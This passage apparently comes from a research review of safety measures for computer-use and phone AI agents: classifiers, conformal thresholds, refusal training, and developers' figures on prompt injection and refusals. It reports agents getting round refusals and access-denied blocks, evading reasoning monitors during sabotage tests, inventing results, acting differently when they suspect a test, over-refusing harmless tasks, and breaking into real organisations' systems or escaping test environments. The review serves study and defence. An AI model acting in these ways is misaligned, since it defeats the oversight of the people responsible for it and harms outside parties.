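WebGuard's labels describe an action's consequences, not whether the user's purpose is harmful. Sending a phishing email and sending a birthday greeting are both labeled HIGH, so the classifier, like any request for confirmation, protects only users who mean no harm. Zheng and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks, so they did not test whether misleading text on a page could also fool the classifier.

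### Checks on device state

A screenshot doesn't show everything an action does. For example, an agent could change a permissions file while the screen looks the same. *OS-Sentinel* describes a safeguard for Android phones that combines fixed rules about the system with a model that evaluates the screen.

The rules first check whether system files have changed. At each step, the software turns the files' size, owner and modification time into a hash, a short code that changes whenever the data change, and flags the step if the hash differs from the previous one. It also searches the text on the screen for sensitive words and patterns such as credit card numbers, and flags the step if the combined risk score is high enough.

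These rules can't tell a legitimate change to a setting from a malicious one, and they would miss an abusive message that contained no sensitive words. The contextual judge, a model that reads the screenshots and the agent's actions, covers such cases. In the main experiments, the system reports a run as unsafe if either part does:

$$\text{unsafe} = \text{rules} \ \vee\ \text{judge}$$

Combining the two parts this way catches more harm, but it also flags every harmless run that either part would flag alone.

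The researchers tested the system on MobileRisk, a set of 204 recorded phone runs, half safe and half unsafe, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Half of the safe runs are corrected versions of unsafe ones, which makes them harder to classify than ordinary phone use. The rule-based checkers from MobileSafetyBench, which their developers wrote for particular tasks, reached 54.5%. The new system reached 71.7% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge and between 57% and 62% with the other five models.

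The published accuracy and F1 scores are enough to calculate how many runs each version flagged. Each number in the table is out of 102 runs.

| Judge | Unsafe runs caught, judge alone → with rules | Safe runs flagged, judge alone → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51 → 78 | 29 → 56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25 → 69 | 9 → 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 → 80 | 39 → 57 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 → about 78 | 33 → about 34 |
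| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54 → 83 | 41 → 68 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 56 → 80 | 41 → 63 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, adding the rules caught 27 more unsafe runs but also flagged 27 more safe ones, so accuracy stayed at 60.8%. F1 rose from 56.0% to 66.1% because it does not count safe runs that were correctly left unflagged. For five of the six judges, the combined system flagged between 44% and 67% of the safe runs.

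The result for Claude 4.5 Sonnet is much better, but it is hard to reconcile with the others. The rules are the same whichever model acts as judge. They added 36 false alarms with GPT-4o mini, so they must produce at least 36 on their own. The combined system reports a run when either the rules or the judge does, so it can't have fewer than 36 with any judge, yet it had about 34 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The judges may have answered differently when the researchers reran them as part of the combined system. Until someone repeats the test, the 71.7% is weaker evidence than the roughly 60% that the other models reached.

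The system is even less precise about when harm begins, which matters for stopping an action in time. The best version scored 31.4 out of 100 on a step-level measure that gives full credit for naming the first unsafe step and partial credit for naming a step close to it.

The researchers also ran 104 of the tasks live on an emulator. Accuracy was 57% to 60% with the three judges they tried, slightly lower than on recordings of the same tasks. They report an average delay of only 66 milliseconds per check, which seems very short for a system that may send screenshots to a remote model. The method doesn't transfer easily to iPhones because the rules need system records that Android makes available.

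### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

*CORA* adds a classifier, the Guardian, that looks at the screen, the user's goal and the proposed action, then gives the action a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1. The phone executes actions with scores up to a threshold $\tau$, which *CORA* chooses to keep the rate of harmful actions within a limit set by the user. For the rest, a second model recommends that the agent ask the user, reconsider or stop. Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed, and text on the screen as evidence instead of instructions.

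To set the threshold, the researchers use $n$ past actions with known outcomes. Let $\ell_i$ be 1 if action $i$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The loss at threshold $\tau$ is 1 only if the action is harmful and the system would have let it through:

$$L_i(\tau) = \ell_i \cdot \mathbb{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}$$

For a budget $\alpha$, the system uses the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

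The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and gets through. With 999 past actions and a budget of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful actions, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. Under the method's assumptions, the expected loss on the next action is at most $\alpha$, even if the Guardian is inaccurate. An inaccurate Guardian leads to a lower threshold and more interruptions.

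The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that every order of the new action and the past ones is equally likely. Phone use breaks this assumption because apps change, each step of a task depends on the previous one, and an attacker can keep changing a planted message until the Guardian gives the resulting action a low score. The researchers reweight the past actions when the mix of apps changes and keep neighbouring steps together when they split the data. Neither measure restores the guarantee against an attacker who adapts.

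Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The formula counts harmful executed actions as a share of all *proposed* actions, although *CORA* describes a 1% budget as ensuring that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. If an agent proposed 1,000 actions and the system executed only 100, ten harmful ones would meet the budget while making up 10% of executed actions. The limit also applies to each action rather than each task, so a 1% budget allows an average of 0.1 harmful actions in a ten-step task, and as many as one task in ten could include one.

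The researchers tested the system on Phone-Harm, a benchmark with 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks. The harmful tasks include malicious requests, planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes. The table compares versions of the phone agent AutoGLM on the harmful tasks.

| Safeguard | Harm rate | Tasks handled correctly | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.58% | 44.4% | 1.6% |
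| Safety prompt | 4.30% | 45.5% | 3.9% |
| Fixed rules | 24.37% | 47.5% | 46.2% |
| General model as critic | 4.30% | 46.5% | 3.9% |
| *CORA* | 4.37% | 79.8% | 19.2% |

The system greatly increased the share of tasks handled correctly, meaning that it intervened when it should have. The main harm rate was slightly higher than the 3.58% measured with no safeguard, although a macro-averaged version fell from 6.42% to 5.34%. The unguarded agent's rate may have been so low because an agent that fails early has fewer chances to do harm. A harm budget can therefore be undemanding, since the agent would meet the 5% budget used in the component tests without any safeguard.

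On the harmless tasks, the rate of unnecessary interventions was only 0.42%. If this is a rate per step, as its size suggests, the system would interrupt about 4% of harmless ten-step tasks, assuming independent errors. The 19.2% rate on the harmful tasks is less certain because it appears to come from five interventions in only 26 cases.

A separate test on 20 harmless navigation tasks found no loss of ability. AutoGLM completed six without the system and eight with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

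The false-alarm rate was much higher on MobileRisk, where the system caught 78 of the 102 unsafe runs but also flagged 55 of the 102 safe ones. *OS-Sentinel* with GPT-4o performed almost the same, catching 78 unsafe runs and flagging 56 safe ones. The two safeguards work very differently, but neither has a clear advantage on these runs.

*CORA* claims the highest F1 among the methods it compares on MobileRisk but doesn't report that result. It also calls the benchmark highly imbalanced, although half of the runs are unsafe. In five of its seven comparison rows, the accuracy, recall and false-alarm rate can't all come from a balanced set, so the F1 scores aren't a fair basis for comparison.

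### Refusal training on agent tasks

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained the agent's own model to stop, rather than adding a separate filter. Their method, MOSAIC, has the model make a plan, optionally write a safety check, and then call a tool, answer or refuse. Refusal is an explicit action that ends the run, so the agent can't apologise and then carry on, as some agents tested on BrowserART did.

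The researchers trained three small open models on about 2,000 tasks involving tools. For each task, the model made four attempts. A judge model compared every pair of attempts and chose the safer and more appropriate one. If $P(t_i, t_j)$ is 1 when the judge prefers attempt $t_i$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 when it prefers $t_j$, the reward for safety is

$$R(t_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(t_i, t_j)$$

The best attempt can earn 3 points and the worst none. Further terms reward the correct format and penalise long outputs. Agarwal and colleagues chose comparisons because scoring each attempt separately can miss when the harm happened. An agent that refuses at once and one that opens a sensitive page before refusing may end in the same state, but the judge can rank the one that stopped earlier higher.

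The next table shows results on tasks outside the training set. The first three columns come from AgentHarm, and the last two from a separate injection benchmark with simulated tools.

| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | ASR, attack in the user's prompt | ASR, attack in tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% → 9% | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% |
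| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 9% → 8% | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% |
| Phi-4 | 6% → 9% | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% |

Qwen2.5 improved most clearly. Its harm score halved, while refusals of harmless tasks rose by only two points. Phi-4 became much more useful but less safe, as both kinds of attack succeeded more often. The success rate of attacks in tool results rose by 11 points, though Agarwal and colleagues call the losses in safety small.

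The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless tasks helps show whether a model became better at telling them apart or just changed how cautious it was overall. The gap widened from 61 to 72 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and from 51 to 69 for Phi-4, so both models became better at making the distinction. It narrowed from 73 to 66 for Qwen3, which refused more tasks of both kinds, with the larger increase for harmless ones.

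The written safety check seems to matter for Qwen2.5. When the researchers trained the model without the check but kept the refusal action, it refused only 59% of harmful tasks, a smaller share than before training. When they used single scores instead of comparisons in training, it refused 79%. But the check can't explain the results for Qwen3, which wrote one in only 0.1% of its turns after training.

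These results support the idea that refusal training can teach models to refuse harmful actions if it includes examples of them. They don't show that a lack of such training caused the original weakness, because the researchers did not train a comparison group on the same number of chat refusals. The tests also used text-based tools, so it is unknown whether the trained models would refuse as often when operating a screen.

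Developers who can't retrain a closed model can still add the safety check and the refusal action to its scaffold. When Agarwal and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's harm score fell from 31% to 7% and GPT-5's from 11% to 6%. The change resembles the safety prompt that made phone agents write down risks before acting, and it had a similar drawback. Refusals of harmless tasks rose from zero to 19% for GPT-4o and to 24% for GPT-5.

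## What developers report about deployed agents

Outside researchers ran most of the tests described so far through models' public interfaces. Developers also test their own models before release and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Unlike most outsiders, developers can switch their product safeguards on and off, so system cards are the best source on what those safeguards add.

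### Harmful requests to the model alone

Anthropic (2026) gave its models control of a computer in a closed-off environment and asked them to carry out 112 harmful tasks. These included spying on people, gathering their data without consent, producing and distributing harmful content, and abusing online services on a large scale. In a separate test, the models worked as coding agents and received 61 cyber-related requests that violate Anthropic's usage policy, ten times each. Both tests ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products.

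| Model | Harmful computer-use tasks refused | Harmful coding requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.6% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.9% | 66.6% |

The computer-use test has 112 tasks, so a rate near 80% has a sampling error of about seven points either way, and the test can't reliably rank the four newer models. The improvement from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 is too large to be chance. The best model still failed to refuse one task in eight. Refusal rates don't measure how much harm the agents completed, so some of those tasks may have been beyond the model's ability.

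Refusing more malicious requests is only an improvement if the model still helps with legitimate ones. Haiku 5.5 improved on both counts, helping with 98.9% of 61 sensitive but permitted security requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the largest of the new models, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate in the comparison but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier release, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often.

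Refusal rates from different system cards are risky to compare, even when the developer is the same. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a blog post on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, reports that Haiku 4.5 refused 77.68% of malicious computer-use tasks, compared with 58.9% in Anthropic's newer results. This 19-point gap for the same model suggests that the tasks, scoring or test setup changed. The nine-point drop from Opus 4.6 (88.34% in the same post) to Opus 5.5 (79.5%) may therefore not be a real decline.

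OpenAI also tests its models without product safeguards. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it gave agents difficult requests based on real conversations and judged their actions as well as their final replies. It found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at recognising potential harm and avoiding harmful actions.

OpenAI's main jailbreak test uses a fixed set of prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. Attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models generated the prompts, which puts those earlier models at a disadvantage in any comparison with Astra. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also tried attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood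 every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models in both tests, but both tests measure harmful assistance in general, so they don't show how well it resists jailbreaks while operating a screen.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*, from October 2025, gives results on Online Mind2Web and WebVoyager. These benchmarks test ordinary web navigation and don't measure whether the model refuses harmful tasks. Independent tests, such as the phone study by Sun and colleagues, are more useful for assessing refusals.

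### Planted instructions

Developers publish more detailed figures on prompt injection, partly because an outside company, Gray Swan, supplies a common benchmark. Anthropic reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5, and was 1.0% for Opus 5.5, all without Anthropic's extra protections.

Attack success rates differ widely between types of agent. Attacks on Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases when it was coding, 4.0% when it called other tools, and 24.4% when it operated a computer through its screen. If Haiku's overall rate of 7.1% is a weighted average of these three rates, screen control makes up between 15% and 29% of the benchmark. Attacks on Opus 5.5 could then succeed in up to about 7% of screen-control cases, even though its overall rate is 1.0%.

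In a second test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 54 scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5, whether it was coding or using a computer. If attempts were independent, the first test's 24.4% success rate within 15 attempts would mean about 1.8% per attempt, at least 18 times as high. The automated attacker had trained against previous Claude models, so it may have done poorly because it had not adapted to the new one. Reporting only the second test would make the model look much more robust.

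OpenAI's results also depend on the attacks used. On its own automated test of planted instructions, OpenAI found that resistance per query rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. On 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, the chance of success within 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

That 8.5% may not be directly comparable with the 1.0% for Opus 5.5. Both come from Gray Swan tests with 15 attempts, but the companies may have used different versions of the benchmark. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Opus had no extra protection. If the attacks were the same, this difference would make Opus's lead more impressive.

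The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even lower figure from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2% would still be consistent with this result. Real attackers can look for the scenarios that work, so their success rate could be higher.

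### What the product safeguards add

VentureBeat describes a test from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that compared the model with and without safeguards as it operated a screen. Without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt fell to 57.1%.

OpenAI's comparison concerns accidental harm. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and measured how often they caused an unintended outcome. It tested them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when it must ask the user before acting. Users get this policy by default.

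| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol produced more than twice as many unintended outcomes without the policy as with it. The policy made much less difference for Astra, which was already careful without the instructions, and had no clear effect on Astra's data disclosures.

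OpenAI's first computer-use products also asked users for confirmation. The January 2025 system card for Operator reported that the agent refused 97% of a set of harmful tasks and, in a test of 607 tasks, asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. A separate monitor caught 99% of 77 injection attempts. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, also asked before consequential actions and required the user to watch some of them, such as sending an email. These checks depend on an attentive user, as they did in RedTeamCUA's tests of Operator, and can't stop a user who intends harm.

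Classifiers can stop such a user, but they may not cover every kind of misuse. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. So a customer who asks for malware may never reach Opus 5.5, which refused only 81.0% of harmful coding requests. Anthropic has also added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. These measures don't obviously cover the computer-use tasks about surveillance or harmful content, where the model's own refusals may matter more.

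The same model can also come with different safeguards for different customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer restrictions in those fields, and organisations must apply for access.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean most of the reduction came from fewer false alarms. The number of blocks alone can't confirm this, because a classifier that missed more harmful requests would also block fewer requests.

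System prompts are also part of the product, and their effect is less predictable. Anthropic found that safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat website, improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests compared with the bare interface. But in tests of long conversations about elections, Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately throughout 93% of them without a system prompt and only 87% on claude.ai. Although these results come from chat, they are a reason not to assume that a product is always safer than the model inside it.

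An agent can keep trying after a product safeguard blocks an action. OpenAI tested what its models did after a second model refused permission for a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was an environment warning, such as an access-denied error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes and that other controls would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts.

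Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can also fail if the agent controls what it writes there. Anthropic tested whether its models could secretly carry out a harmful side task while doing an assigned job. Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, it succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in its products, but found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to sabotage a task. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. More capable agents may therefore need monitors that rely less on their reasoning.

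### Why developers' figures can look better

One common explanation is that developers test the whole product while academics test the bare model. This can explain differences in injection rates and accidental harm, where the whole product and the bare model gave very different results for some models, but not the high refusal rates in Anthropic's computer-use tests, which ran without product safeguards.

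CoderLegion gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate in Anthropic's tests as 86.08%, also without extra safeguards. In the phone study by Sun and colleagues, the same model refused only 32.4% of harassment tasks at the first step. Later refusals might narrow the gap, but the choice of tasks probably accounts for much of it. Sun and colleagues based their tasks on laws and regulations, while Anthropic chose tasks to test harms that it cares about and trains its models to refuse, so its models should do better on those tasks.

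A scoring rubric can also be too strict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found that some harmful-request results for Anthropic's November 2026 models had slipped noticeably. He suspects that the model was often right and the rubric wrong. Without the individual tasks and replies, readers can't tell whether the filter got worse or the model got better at judging borderline requests.

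The advantage of unpublished tasks is that they can't leak into other companies' training data. But the developer that wrote them also trains the model, and outsiders can't check how closely its training tasks resembled the test tasks. OpenAI partly addresses this by using held-out attackers and building some tests after Astra finished training, though readers still have to trust its account of both.

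Outside evaluators can check some of developers' claims directly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Frontier Design both tested Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). They and the UK AI Security Institute also tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. This doesn't mean they repeated the 112 computer-use tasks or confirmed the refusal rates.

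Anyone with access to a model can send it a new set of harmful tasks and compare the results with the developer's claims. But outsiders generally can't rerun the developer's private tasks, switch individual classifiers on and off, or count how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use. If a request fails, they may not know whether the model refused it or a classifier blocked it.

According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 remarked more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model refuses because it suspects a test, its refusal rate could be higher in the laboratory than with real users. Academic benchmarks that use imitation websites are probably at least as exposed to this problem as system cards.

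### Real misuse and incidents during testing

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few key decisions.

According to Anthropic, the model complied because the operators posed as legitimate security testers and split the work into tasks that looked routine. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, investigated it over about ten days, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. Account monitoring exposed the campaign after the model's refusals had failed to prevent it and some of the intrusions had succeeded.

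Outside security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing technical evidence, such as the traces an intrusion leaves on a network, that would let others verify its account. Some also doubted that the agent had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic partly supported this doubt by reporting that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, which the operators then had to check. The case is good evidence that disguised requests have worked outside the laboratory, but it can't show how common such misuse is, because Anthropic can report only the campaigns it detects.

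In the best-known incidents of 2026, agents took actions on outside systems that nobody had requested. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. It also recounts OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents show how well agents stay within an assigned task rather than how often they refuse harmful requests.
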